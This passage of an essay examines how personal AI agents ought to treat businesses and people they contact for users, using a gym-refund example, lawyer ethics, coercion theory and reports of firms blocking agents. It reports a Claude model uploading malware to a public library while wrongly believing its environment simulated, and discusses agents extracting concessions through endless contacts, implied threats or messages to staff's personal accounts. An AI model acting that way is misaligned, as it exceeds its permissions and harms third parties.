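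This is an easy case because the airline has given a clear rule and the only way round it is fraud. It would be harder if the airline had said that its staff may waive the fee at their discretion. A persistent model could then keep calling until it reached someone in a generous mood, without lying. Clubic and Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describe the revision in some detail, and neither reports a rule about how often the model may contact the same person.

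The revision may also have given users more say over what happens to others. OpenAI ranks its rules by who can override them, and Infobae reports that controlling and communicating side effects is now a user-level principle. It used to be a root-level principle, which users couldn't change. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi regrets the move because users can explicitly override user-level principles. The post also includes an AI model's opinion that little has changed in practice. If a receptionist's lost afternoon counts as a side effect of getting a refund, the user who wants the refund might be able to waive the rule that protects her. Other parts of the Spec could still stop the agent, but a duty to a third party offers less protection if the user can override it.

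Both documents describe how the companies hope their models will behave. OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. In Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's in-house think tank, says he wouldn't claim that Claude follows its constitution "100 percent of the time". The article also describes a Claude model that uploaded malware to a public software library to complete a task, after wrongly concluding that the internet it was using was simulated. Neither document binds Meta or SpaceX, whose agents already phone businesses.

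### The receptionist has no judge

Someone might object that lawyers are the wrong model for agents. Courts can tolerate one-sided advocates because a trained opponent answers them and a judge decides. A receptionist has no lawyer and no judge to rule a question out of order, and three members may be waiting at her desk. Agents modelled on lawyers could end up being allowed to behave in ways that are acceptable only with a court's safeguards.

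The objection justifies rejecting Brougham's standard for agents, but it also strengthens the case for duties to the other side. If a lawyer may not lie to a third person when a judge could catch the lie, an agent has even less excuse when nobody could. Lawyers do much of their work outside court, in letters and phone calls, and Rules 4.1 and 4.4 apply there too. Under Rule 4.3, a lawyer dealing with someone who has no lawyer may not pretend to be neutral and must try to correct any misunderstanding about the lawyer's role. An agent that followed this rule would say at the start of a call that it is software acting for a customer, and would correct a receptionist who mistook it for the customer.

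The comparison with lawyers doesn't provide a way to enforce an agent's duties to other people. A lawyer who harasses people can lose her licence, and her victims know where to complain. The gym's receptionist would have to work out which company made the agent, and then hope that it acted on the complaint. Harassment and extortion laws apply only to the worst conduct.

A judge also decides who is right, which good manners can't do. In the towel case, the agent and the manager could both be honest and still disagree indefinitely. Calling the front desk again won't settle the disagreement, because the receptionist has no more authority than before. An agent with a serious claim does better to take it to someone who can decide it, such as a small claims court or the card company's dispute service. That is a stronger step than another phone call, but arguably fairer to the receptionist, because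 she no longer has to deal with the argument.

### Why an agent should refuse what its user may do

The woman in the gym case might ask why her agent has scruples. She may lawfully phone the gym ten times, burst into tears, or stay in the lobby, saying she won't leave, until someone asks her to go. It seems odd that software she pays for won't do the same for her.

Stephen Pepper made a strong version of this argument for lawyers in *The Lawyer's Amoral Ethical Role* (1986). He reasoned that people need lawyers to use the law, so a lawyer who refuses lawful help on moral grounds substitutes her conscience for the client's choice. If many lawyers do so, they begin to govern people, though nobody appointed them to. The argument is stronger for AI because a client turned away by one lawyer can find another, whereas a few companies write the rules for agents that millions of people use.

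One answer is that the agent can decline to do something for her without forbidding it. She can still ring the gym herself. Anthropic similarly describes a locksmith who breaks into a house as more culpable than one whose student does. An agent that tells the lie or makes the threatening call does the wrong itself, as Fried's loyal lawyer would.

Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message, because its response works more like a policy than a single choice. Suppose 1,000 people ask their agents to get a change fee waived. A policy of never inventing a bereavement does not hurt honest users, since those who really are bereaved can say so. A policy of never following up an unanswered email would be much worse, because many people with good claims would fail to get the waiver. The exercise therefore supports a firm rule against lying but not a general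 rule against persistence.

Pepper's argument still mostly holds for tactics that are honest and lawful but disagreeable, such as a third call in version A after a manager has refused. Reasonable people differ about whether that is rude, and a provider that forbids it imposes its own taste on everyone. This is a reason to keep the agent's duties few, to publish them, and to have the agent be open about stopping. Anthropic wants Claude to act as a "transparent conscientious objector" when it declines part of a task, so that the user knows what it has left undone. An agent that followed this approach and stopped after the manager's second refusal would report what the manager said and what it had not tried. If the woman thinks another call is worthwhile, she can make it herself, though it will take 20 minutes of her time too.

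## The case for the recipient: volume and the right to refuse

An agent could meet every duty that a lawyer owes to third persons and still add to a problem. Suppose 200 former members of the gym each have an agent that says it is software, tells the truth and phones once to ask for a refund. No single call wrongs the receptionist, but at 20 minutes each, the calls would fill more than eight of her working days while members waited at her desk.

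People who take the recipient's side argue that the harm comes from the total number of requests, so examining them one at a time won't reveal it. They think the gym may set terms for dealing with agents, or refuse to deal with them, without showing that any particular agent misbehaved. A business already chooses its opening hours and whether to take phone calls. It made those choices when each call also took some of the caller's time.

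### A flood of legitimate requests

Brad Birnbaum (2026), in *Your Customers Just Got an AI Agent*, compares the volume of requests from customers' agents to a denial-of-service attack, which floods a computer system with requests until it can't serve ordinary users. He expects agents to read refund policies more closely than people do and find wording they can exploit. In his view, one customer with a loophole is a normal cost of doing business, but thousands of agents using the same loophole can overwhelm a company. Because the problem is volume, he writes, nobody "debates whether each individual request is legitimate".

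The comparison is fair about capacity but a poor guide to the remedy. An engineer can discard attack traffic without wronging anyone, but if the gym discards 200 refund requests, it wrongs the people whose requests are valid.

Birnbaum has worked in customer service technology for more than 25 years. He urges companies to verify agents' identities, track how often agents appear in support queues and build systems to filter them. Many companies would presumably buy the tools to do this from his industry, so he may have an interest in raising alarm, though he advises companies not to block agents outright. He has seen dozens of examples on social media but doesn't report how many requests any company received.

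Some companies still get very few requests from agents. Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween, and agents placed only 500 food orders and booked four rides, according to Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*. But orders bring in money, unlike refund requests, so we can infer little about support queues from these figures, and some recipients have reported large numbers of complaints.

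### Why an agent keeps asking

This example, with invented numbers, shows how repeated attempts can wear a recipient down when each one takes the agent little effort. An agent seeks a $60 refund from a gym. The first contact has a 0.30 chance of success, and each later contact has 0.6 times the chance of the one before. Every contact costs the gym $7 to handle, based on 20 minutes of a receptionist's time at $21 an hour.

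A caller who considers only her own interests contacts someone again if doing so is worth more to her than it costs her. The nth contact is worth $60 × 0.30 × 0.6ⁿ⁻¹ on average.

| Contact | Chance of success if earlier ones failed | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | $18.00 |
| 2 | 0.18 | $10.80 |
| 3 | 0.108 | $6.48 |
| 10 | 0.0030 | $0.18 |
| 11 | 0.0018 | $0.11 |
| 12 | 0.0011 | $0.07 |

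A person whose time costs $12 a contact stops after one contact, because the second is worth only $10.80. An agent that costs $0.10 a contact stops after 11. If the agent also counted the $7 each contact costs the gym, the total cost would be $7.10 a contact, and it would stop after two.

The nine contacts after the second raise the user's overall chance of a refund from about 43 per cent to 56 per cent, which is worth about $8 to her. They cost the gym about $30 in handling on average. That average accounts for the many cases in which the agent gets the refund before the eleventh contact and stops.

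If the claim is invalid and the manager knows that the agent will try 11 times, refusing every time costs her $77. Paying at the first contact costs $67, including the $7 for handling it. She saves $10 by paying a claim she believes is worthless, even though nobody has lied to her or threatened her.

But she will face that choice more than once. Suppose ten former members with invalid claims would have sent agents anyway. Refusing them all costs $770 and paying them all costs $670. If two more people hear that the gym pays and send their own agents, paying all twelve costs $804. Such news travels quickly, since pleased users post their agents' calls and a provider could let its agents learn which businesses give in. If all 200 former members claimed, paying them would cost the gym $13,400.

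Refusing is therefore the better policy, even though it loses money in a single case. But it deters agents only if they learn from it, and they can try again with almost no effort. One lenient manager somewhere in the chain could keep them calling. The gym would then want a way to refuse that costs it less than $7, and the obvious one is to block the agent.

Counting the other side's costs makes less sense for a debt, as in version A, than for a favour. The gym could avoid the $77 by paying what it owes, and an agent that stopped after two contacts to spare the gym would often leave the woman without her $60. Such an agent would also reward inefficiency, because it would stop after one contact if the gym's handling cost rose to $11.

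### Friction as a filter

In the example, the person's $12 helped the gym by keeping most weak claims away. *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982) gave economists a way to analyse such burdens, which it called ordeals. An ordeal is a burden, such as a long wait or a tedious form, that people must bear to qualify for a benefit and that gives nothing to anyone else.

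Their example, which Eyal and Herlitz quote, has two people who are both eligible for a benefit. One would gain 100 units of well-being from it and the other only 10. If applying reduces each person's well-being by 11 units, the second doesn't apply, while the first does and still gains 89. This shows which of them needs the benefit more without anyone having to interview them. Ordeals can also deter people outside the intended group who change their behaviour to qualify. MIT's *Section Handout #11* (2002), a summary of the paper for students, calls these people "impostors".

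A gym's hold time may work in a similar way, whether or not anyone planned it. A former member who is sure the gym owes her $60 will probably wait longer than one who is trying her luck. But the filter is crude, because it measures how much trouble someone will bear rather than whether the gym owes her money. Zeckhauser's later paper on health care, *Strategic Sorting*, describes people who value a service more as "presumed" to be more willing to bear the ordeal. That presumption is doubtful for refunds, because $60 is worth the same to someone whether or not the gym owed it, and willingness to wait also depends on how much free time someone has.

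A refund also differs from the benefits in the original theory. A government with a limited budget has some reason to find out who wants a benefit most, but the gym in version A has none, because the woman is entitled to her money however little she needs it.

An agent spares its user the ordeal. If agents cut the burden of applying from 11 units to 0.1, both people in the example would apply. The hours on hold helped nobody, so eliminating them is a gain. But the gym also loses its filter, as with the third-time callers, and checking each claim instead is expensive in disputes like the one over the towel.

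Firms may also add hurdles that software can't pass, such as an in-person visit or a test that the caller is human. Chris Canal, who runs the AI safety evaluator EquiStamp, warned that blocking agents would also make browsing more annoying for people, according to Infobae's *Los agentes de IA prometían hacer compras y reservas* (2026). Customers without an agent would then face more friction, partly because other customers use them.

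### Who refuses agents, and why

Amazon began to block Muse on the night of September 20, 2026, after Meta declined a request to remove the bot from Amazon's store, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026). Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) lists Amazon's three complaints: Meta hadn't told Amazon that Muse would use the store, Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, and it appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta has said that Muse can use stored credentials without seeing them.

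Amazon also has money at stake. Its advertising, which depends on people looking at its pages, earned more than $68 billion in 2025 (The Paypers, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access*, 2026). Amazon's own agent, Buy for Me, shops on other brands' sites, though it identifies itself and lets brands opt out.

United Airlines followed on November 11. The airline cited the danger of sharing account details, the chance of unintended purchases, and federal rules that require travellers themselves to confirm that their bags contain nothing banned, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. Its chief executive, Scott Kirby, also said he didn't want to create "another middleman". The new terms require written permission for any agent on United's site or app, even one that a person supervises, according to Search Engine Journal's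 *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open*. The terms exempt ordinary browsers and assistive technology.

JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts in October that outside agents were too risky for clients and the bank. "You don’t want rogue agents, and it could be thousands of them," he said, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. Agents can still read some account data through approved intermediaries, but they can't send money or pay bills. Citigroup and Charles Schwab took similar positions that month. Wells Fargo instead lets customers use agents at their own risk, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026).

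Most of these reasons concern security and control rather than volume. Schwab was stopping only 10 to 20 attempts a week by agents to move clients' money. The closest argument to one about volume is that automated searches cost money. Henry Harteveldt, an aviation analyst, told CBS News that United surely wants to avoid the expense of a surge in them. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* (2026) reports Amazon's argument that AI traffic forces it to filter out false advertising views before it bills advertisers. The bans show that large firms want the right to refuse agents, but they are weak evidence that the number of requests hurts those firms.

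Some blocks are accidental. Walmart has an agreement with Meta, but Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (2026) found that Walmart's tests for human visitors have stopped Meta's Muse. A deliberate block on a website does not keep an agent from phoning or emailing. According to CBS News, Wajo, the company behind an agent named Fo, has human assistants who can finish a job when an institution blocks the software.

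### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

US courts have begun to consider whether a customer's permission is enough for an AI agent to use a company's site. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop inside customers' Amazon accounts. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of those accounts while the case continued. According to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Perplexity’s Comet*, she found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered them with the users' permission but without Amazon's, and treated the two permissions as separate requirements.

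The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out her order on August 4. The main law in the case, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is an anti-hacking statute that applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation. The judges reasoned that Comet's assistant is a tool, not a person, so the customer is the one accessing Amazon (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for using agents. In September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

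The ruling does not oblige Amazon to serve agents. The court decided only what "access" means and noted that Amazon may still regulate its site through its terms of service. Less than seven weeks later, Amazon relied on those terms to block Muse, although they bind the shopper and not Meta. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, worries that Perplexity's users could break rules they never knew about, but he also sees why the law might back a site that has clearly refused an agent.

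Amazon has since amended its complaint. According to Eslinger (2026) in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, a federal judge dismissed part of the complaint but allowed the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. The dispute was still open in early December.

### The argument from delegation

Many defenders of agents think a business has no good reason to care whether a customer clicks a button herself or has software do it. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that anyone entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an authorised agent. The agent exercises the user's right rather than one of its own, much as a relative who makes medical decisions for an unconscious patient exercises the patient's authority. On this view, an agent is another way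 of browsing, and a website shouldn't dictate which browser its visitors use.

One objection is that many services forbid customers to lend their accounts to friends. Pattison and colleagues answer that a friend gets something he might otherwise have paid for, whereas software would never have been a customer. That is right about the software, but the answer is incomplete because a company provides it. They partly address this by arguing that an agent which gathers training data for its provider has exceeded what the user authorised.

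They would also require agents to identify themselves, and platforms to disclose which agents they block and why. Any restriction should serve its stated aim, be the mildest measure that works and do more good than harm. Platforms could restrict agents to limit server load, prevent fraud or protect other people's privacy, but not to lock customers in or keep competitors out.

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) reach a similar position through economics. In their model, a user, an agent provider and a platform each invest before bargaining over the gains. If the platform controls access, it can wait until the user has set up her routines and the provider has adapted its agent to the site, then demand a larger share by threatening to shut the agent out. Expecting this, the user and the provider invest too little. If the user controls access, that threat weakens, but the provider has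 too little reason to be careful, since some of the costs fall on the platform, other users and counterparties.

Zhang and Xu propose a compromise that protects only certified agents. To qualify, an agent would have to keep to rate limits, leave auditable records and act on an authorisation that the user can withdraw. A platform could not refuse a certified agent merely for being automated, but could still refuse uncertified ones. Their simulations support this arrangement, but they chose the numbers to illustrate the model, so the results do not estimate what would happen on Amazon.

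Neither paper defends unlimited contact, which narrows their disagreement with the recipient's side. Pattison and colleagues say platforms have told them that an agent answering one query can produce 20 times a person's traffic, and they accept restrictions where volume does real harm. They also caution against blaming agents for other bots' traffic. By some estimates, programs collecting training data produced up to 32 times as much traffic in 2025 as agents acting for users.

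People still disagree about how much the argument "she may do it herself" justifies. The woman may phone the gym as often as she likes, and the gym never needed to limit her calls because each one cost her $12. Her agent can make the same call for 10 cents. A permission that was harmless when few people used it fully can become harmful when everyone does, so a rule that was reasonable for customers may not be reasonable for their agents.

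Amazon customers also have standing permission to use their accounts, subject to Amazon's terms, whereas the woman has no standing permission to make the receptionist hear the same request ten times. She has no right to an answer, so the manager may hang up on her. The manager may do the same to the agent, since delegation gives it only what its user had.

Pattison and colleagues also tie their demand for justification to power, addressing it to private actors that have power over other people's lawful conduct. Amazon fits that description well, but someone selling a used coat online does not. If she would rather deal with the buyer than with his software, it seems excessive to make her prove a concrete harm first.

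### When refusal protects unfair friction

The most serious objection to the recipient's case is that a firm can use its right to refuse in order to keep money it should not have. Neale Mahoney suspects that firms block agents to protect revenue, and banks have a reason to do so. National Law Review reports that checking accounts pay about 0.1 per cent on average, while alternatives pay between 3.3 and 5 per cent. By one estimate, agents could cost banks $47 billion a year by moving people's idle cash. Meanwhile, *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the bank is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, to move customers' funds to where they earn more.

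The security worries are still real. When an agent logs in with a customer's password, the bank can't tell it from the customer and has no separate record of what it did. A block can protect customers from fraud and also protect the bank from competition, and an outsider can't easily tell which purpose mattered more.

Infobae reports that Meta responded to the blocks by arguing that rejecting a personal agent means rejecting the customer behind it. That is an exaggeration when the customer can book the same flight herself in five minutes, but it is true when doing the task without an agent is so slow that many people give up. Toyota Motor Credit made customers cancel in writing. If it had also refused letters from agents, some of those customers would have kept paying because they didn't have time to write.

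A firm's right to refuse agents should therefore be weaker where the firm may owe the user something. The gym could turn away every automated call and still accept one emailed claim, from a person or an agent, with the contract attached. That should get the woman her $60 in version A, and it gets her an answer in version B. Contact limits or a small charge might also protect the front desk, but charging for a valid claim would make the debt harder to collect.

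Recipients also need agents to identify themselves before they can set terms for them. Meta is developing a protocol, Poppy, to tell companies when an agent is acting for a customer. A company could use that signal to send agents to a suitable channel or to shut them out. The Meta employee whose insurer kept hanging up on Muse has already seen that an agent can be refused when the other side knows what it is. If most recipients respond that way, providers will have a reason not to have their agents identify themselves, and a receptionist who would gladly have dealt with agents by email will keep answering them by phone.

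## Where pressing a claim turns into extraction

People disagree about an agent that tells the truth, stays polite and keeps asking, but hardly anyone would defend one that lies to a receptionist or frightens her. Philosophers have given fairly precise accounts of when a threat is wrong, and economists have studied how bargainers get each other to give way. Neither group was writing about a caller that never tires, but together their work suggests four questions to ask about any step an agent might take.

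### Threats, offers and baselines

Most modern discussion of coercion starts from a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, he thought that coercion occurs when one person credibly warns another that a certain choice will bring a consequence she would rather avoid, and she gives up that choice at least partly because of the warning.

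An ordinary offer has much the same form as a threat. A travel agent who won't provide a holiday unless the customer pays is also attaching an unwelcome consequence to a choice. The difference depends on the baseline, the situation against which we measure the proposal. If refusing would leave someone worse off than the baseline, the proposal is a threat. A robber's victim would normally keep both her money and her life, but the travel agent's customer wouldn't normally get a free holiday.

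The baseline can mean what usually happens or what morally ought to happen, and these sometimes differ. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does some task. The proposal is an offer compared with a usual morning, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because the owner has no right to beat anyone. Nozick would use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which here is the moral one, so the proposal counts as a threat.

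The same problem arises at the gym. Suppose the gym ignores most refund requests, but the manager offers the woman $30 to close the matter. In version A, where the contract entitles her to $60, she gets $30 more than she usually would, but the gym keeps $30 it owes her. In version B, where the gym owes her nothing, the $30 is a gift. So it is hard to say who is pressing whom without knowing what the gym owes.

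Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is the standard work on coercion, added a further condition. He argued that a threat is coercive only if carrying it out would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be and she has no reasonable choice but to give in. When an agent calls a gym for the tenth time over $60, it implicitly threatens to call again. Perhaps a business shouldn't have to put up with that, but each call costs the gym about $7 to handle and the manager can hang up. She therefore has a reasonable alternative to giving in, so the agent isn't coercing her by Wertheimer's test.

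Other philosophers define coercion without asking whether anyone acted wrongly. Kiener's *Coercion* describes Joel Feinberg's view that coercion depends on how harmful a person considers her alternatives and how much psychological pressure she feels. On that view, ten messages might coerce an anxious person selling a second-hand coat but would have little effect on a gym chain.

Extraction is therefore broader than coercion. Another of Nozick's ideas, the unproductive exchange, describes the tenth call better. Berman explains in *Blackmail* (2011) that the buyer in such an exchange ends up no better off than if the seller had never had anything to do with her, and that the seller proposed to do something only so that she would pay him not to. In Nozick's example, a neighbour plans an ugly structure on his own land. Paying him to drop the plan is an ordinary deal if he really wants the structure,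 but an unproductive exchange if he drew up the plan only to be paid for dropping it.

In version B, a manager who pays $60 to stop the calls is in the second position. Critics think Nozick's idea is a poor reason to make anything a crime, and Berman doubts that Nozick meant it as one. The idea still explains what is wrong with the manager's bargain, which gives her only relief from a nuisance the agent created.

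### Why a lawful threat can still be wrong

Berman accepts that if you may do something, you may ordinarily threaten to do it. A defender of the agent might therefore argue that it may warn the gym that the woman will call again, complain to a regulator or post a bad review, since she may lawfully do all three. Blackmail is the best-known exception to this rule. Someone who learns that a man is cheating on his wife may tell her, and may ask the man for money, but may not demand $10,000 from him for keeping quiet. Legal scholars have long struggled to explain why combining two permitted acts is wrong.

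Some economists think blackmail is wrong because it wastes resources, since a blackmailer might spend $200 digging up a secret and then charge $300 to keep it secret. This doesn't explain much about AI agents, which could search a gym's inspection records for a few cents. An agent that offered to keep a safety violation quiet for $60 would waste almost nothing, but the offer would seem just as bad.

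James Lindgren explains blackmail as bargaining with someone else's chips. The wife has an interest in knowing about the affair, and the blackmailer sells that interest for his own gain. A gym review is similar because it is useful mainly to people choosing a gym. Berman objects that Lindgren doesn't explain why it is wrong to sell other people's chips but not to waste them. The woman could, for example, never write a review.

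Michael Gorr argues that a blackmailer has a duty either to reveal the secret or to keep it, and is willing to violate that duty for money. Feinberg thought that sometimes there is no duty to do either. Feinberg seems right about gym reviews, which nobody has to write and most gyms have no right to prevent.

Berman's own theory concerns what a threat reveals about the person making it. Exposing someone for good reasons can be acceptable, but offering to keep quiet for cash suggests that those reasons were not the real motive. In one example, activists threaten to expose a politician's hypocrisy unless he changes his position on a bill. If he changes it, he is less of a hypocrite, so dropping the threat is consistent with their reason for making it.

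We can apply this test to the gym. In version A, the agent might warn the manager that its user will post a review saying the gym won't refund money it owes. If the gym then pays, that is no longer true, and dropping the review hides fairly little. Suppose that in version B the woman's complaint is about dirty showers, and the agent offers to keep quiet about them for $60. The showers will be just as dirty after the gym pays. A warning about a review is therefore easier to defend when settling the claim would fix the problem described in the review.

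Some libertarians would allow both. Block and McGee, in *Blackmail from A to Z*, give a threatened bad book review as an example of a lawful act joined to a lawful request, and reserve "extortion" for threats to do something clearly unlawful. It may also matter who proposes the deal. According to *The Second Paradox of Blackmail* (2015), lawyers commonly treat the deal as permissible bribery when the person with something to hide offers to pay. A manager who offers $60 for the removal of a review can hardly complain of pressure if nobody had hinted at such a trade, but people choosing a gym lose the same information whoever proposes it.

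Berman sees little problem with threatening to sue for compensation. The claim belongs to the person making it, so he may drop it in return for payment, provided he believes in good faith that it is valid. Threatening to report a crime is harder to justify because the public also has an interest in hearing about crimes. A complaint to a consumer regulator seems to fall between the two. The woman may reasonably say that she will complain unless the gym pays. But if the gym is withholding refunds from hundreds of members, her agent shouldn't promise to keep that from the regulator in exchange for her $60.

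### Commitments and "final" positions

The agent can put heavy pressure on the gym without saying anything false. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, studied negotiations in which both sides would rather reach a deal than not, but each wants better terms for itself. His main finding is that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to back down.

In his example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 wants to pay only $16,000. He could lie about what it is worth to him, or he could make a binding bet with someone else that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. Once the seller can see that the bet is real, the buyer can hold out for $16,000 just by telling the truth.

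Schelling notes that a representative with fixed instructions can serve the same purpose. A personal agent could do this if the user told it to accept nothing below $60 and to call every day until the gym pays, then switched off her phone for a week. The agent could then truthfully say that it has no authority to accept less. Usually, though, she can change its instructions with a text message, so an agent that says "I can't accept less" without mentioning that it could ask her gives a false impression, even if the words are accurate.

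Threats can also be more credible when divided into small steps, because carrying out the first few shows that the rest will follow. After five phone calls, the manager expects a sixth even if no one mentions it. A rule that covered only the agent's words would not address this pressure.

Firms also use commitment to resist pressure. A receptionist who can't issue refunds protects the gym, like a representative with fixed instructions. The familiar reply that an exception for one customer would mean an exception for everyone also protects it. Schelling adds that being impossible to reach can protect people from extortion, since a racketeer can't sell protection to someone he never finds at home. Unfortunately, a gym can use the same tactic to avoid people it owes money.

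### Four questions to ask of any step

Negotiators' own views of what is acceptable also offer guidance. In *Extending and testing a five factor model of ethical and unethical bargaining*, Robinson, Lewicki and Donahue (2000) asked MBA students on a negotiation course to rate the appropriateness of 30 deceptive tactics on a seven-point scale. The ratings fell into five groups, which Pollack lists in *How SINS ful Are You?* as traditional competitive bargaining, attacking an opponent's network, false promises, misrepresentation and inappropriate information gathering.

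The scale is a useful reminder that bargainers can mislead people in several ways and can also go after the people around an opponent. But it measures the opinions of business students, who had chosen to study negotiation. A receptionist answering the phone has not agreed to negotiate. Because the scale covers deceptive tactics, it also has no category for repeating an honest request until someone gives in.

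The philosophy and the bargaining research together suggest four questions.

1. Does the other side owe what the agent is asking for? Without an answer, it is hard to tell a threat from an offer. Dare's distinction between mere-zeal and hyper-zeal also depends on it.
2. Does the step give the other side a new reason, fact or offer, or only a new cost? If there is only a new cost, any concession buys relief from the agent.
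3. Is everything the agent says true, including any claim that the matter is urgent or that a position is final? "She needs an answer by five" is false if nothing happens at five.
4. Does the burden fall on someone with the power to decide? Pressure on anyone else can work only by making that person unhappy enough to pass it on.

A bad answer is a strong reason against a step, but other reasons can outweigh it. Berman suggests that even a coercive threat might be justified against a scientist who has found a cure for Alzheimer's disease and refuses to reveal it at any price.

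### The gym case, step by step

The table assumes that the agent tells the truth throughout and identifies itself as software.

| Step | What it adds | Who bears the burden | Version A: the gym owes $60 | Version B: the gym owes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second email, after silence | A chance to answer a message the gym may have missed | Staff who handle refunds | Fair | Fair |
| Tenth email with the same content | Only a cost | Staff who handle refunds | Defensible only if nobody has answered | Extraction |
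| Request for a manager | A decision from someone who can make one | The manager, after a brief call to the front desk | Fair | Fair once |
| Complaint to a regulator | An outside opinion, and some work for the gym | The gym and an official | Fair | Unfair, unless the contract term itself may be unlawful |
| Honest review, posted without a demand | Information for other customers | The gym | Fair | Fair if it mentions what the contract allows |
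| Review offered as a bargaining chip | A threat to the gym's reputation | The manager | Depends on what the review is about | Extraction |
| Message to the receptionist's personal account | Embarrassment or fear | Someone who can't decide | Extraction | Extraction |

The three views differ most over the tenth email. Suppose that in version A the manager has considered the claim and refused it. The gym owes the money, but the email contains nothing new. Someone who favours a tireless advocate would send it anyway, because the gym can end the emails at any time by paying. Someone who thinks an advocate also has duties to the other side would have the agent stop writing and take the claim to someone who can decide it. A defender of the recipient would let the gym block further emails once it has given one proper answer.

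The middle position seems best, provided that taking the claim elsewhere is cheap. If court fees would exceed what the woman could recover, she may have no better option than sending another email. That makes the email easier to forgive, but it still doesn't give the manager a reason to change her mind.

It is unfair to press the gym's receptionist for a refund she can't grant, but she may be the only person the agent can reach. If agents could never trouble staff who lack authority, firms would gain by putting such staff at every desk and making everyone else hard to reach. A reasonable compromise is for the agent to ask her once who decides and how to contact them. It would be better for her if the gym published an email address for this, because then she wouldn't have to take even that call. If she says there is nobody to contact, the agent should stop asking the front desk and complain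 elsewhere.

All three views can accept a regulator complaint in version A, because it puts the dispute before someone with authority. In version B, an agent might file one hoping the gym will pay $60 to avoid answering it. An advocate with duties would refuse to do that, as would anyone who justifies persistence by the debt owed. The agent could still ask the regulator whether the contract term is fair, if it says plainly that the contract contains the term.

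Posting an honest review isn't extraction if the agent asks for nothing in return, but the volume of reviews could still be a problem. Readers tend to assume that someone who wrote a long review felt strongly enough to spend an evening on it. If 200 agents each post one within minutes of a refusal, readers could badly misjudge how angry the gym's customers are, even if every word is accurate.

The views disagree again about using the review as a bargaining chip, even in version A. A tireless advocate would use it, since the gym owes the money and the review would be true. An advocate with duties might allow a warning that the user will review the unpaid refund, but not an offer to hide unrelated faults. The recipient's side would probably object to both, because a manager worried about ratings may pay without checking whether the claim is valid. She could protect herself by refusing to discuss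 reviews and refunds together. Schelling describes a similar defence in trade talks, where negotiators without authority to discuss other goods are harder to threaten over them.

Messaging the receptionist's personal account is wrong on every view, even if the gym owes the money and the message is polite. She doesn't owe the $60. The argument for a tireless advocate was about overcoming obstacles that firms create, and that doesn't justify intruding on her evenings. Even without a threat, learning that the agent has found her may frighten her.

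### Cases that strain the questions

Some firms ignore valid claims completely. If nine emails have gone unanswered, a tenth adds no new argument, but nobody has considered the old one. Silence leaves the woman without even a refusal to dispute, and the gym could end the emails by replying. The case for a tireless advocate is strongest here, especially over sums too small for a court. The gym has little ground to object, since it can't claim a right to set terms for refund requests if it answers none of them. The agent should still allow a fair chance to respond, which ten emails in an hour would not, and try other routes, such as the head office.

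A sincere mistake is harder to judge. Suppose the woman cancelled on day 20 and remembers a salesman promising refunds for 30 days, but the contract says 14. Berman's good-faith condition would excuse her if she threatened to sue. Her agent has less of an excuse because it can read the contract, and it shouldn't rely on her honest belief once it has seen evidence that she is wrong. It should tell her what the contract says before contacting anyone. If she still wants to go ahead, it can tell the gym that she remembers a spoken promise, which may matter legally, but it can't say that the contract requires a refund.

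The agent can tell the gym what its user remembers, as long as it doesn't present her memory as a term of the contract. A tireless advocate might object that this means judging its own user's case, but the agent is still putting her side to the gym. If the manager investigates and finds no sign of the promise, further calls are hard to distinguish from those in version B.

In an emergency, the agent may have to do things that would otherwise be unfair. Suppose the heating fails in January in the flat where the user's 84-year-old father lives, and nobody answers the landlord's emergency line. The agent calls the line ten times in an hour with the same message, then phones a neighbour who has a key to the boiler room. The neighbour owes the family nothing, but a few unwanted calls matter much less than an old man in a freezing flat, and the tenth call may reach someone who has just returned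 to the phone. All three views can accept this. Because users may call everything urgent, the agent should be able to say what will happen, to whom and how soon. It should also stop calling once someone has taken charge.

Suppose the woman instead wants to borrow a van from her friend Tom, who owes her nothing. Her agent asks politely, and he says he would rather not. The agent could write again with a real offer, such as that she will fill the tank or borrow the van for less time. A third message asking whether he has "had a chance to reconsider" would only add the discomfort of refusing a friend again.

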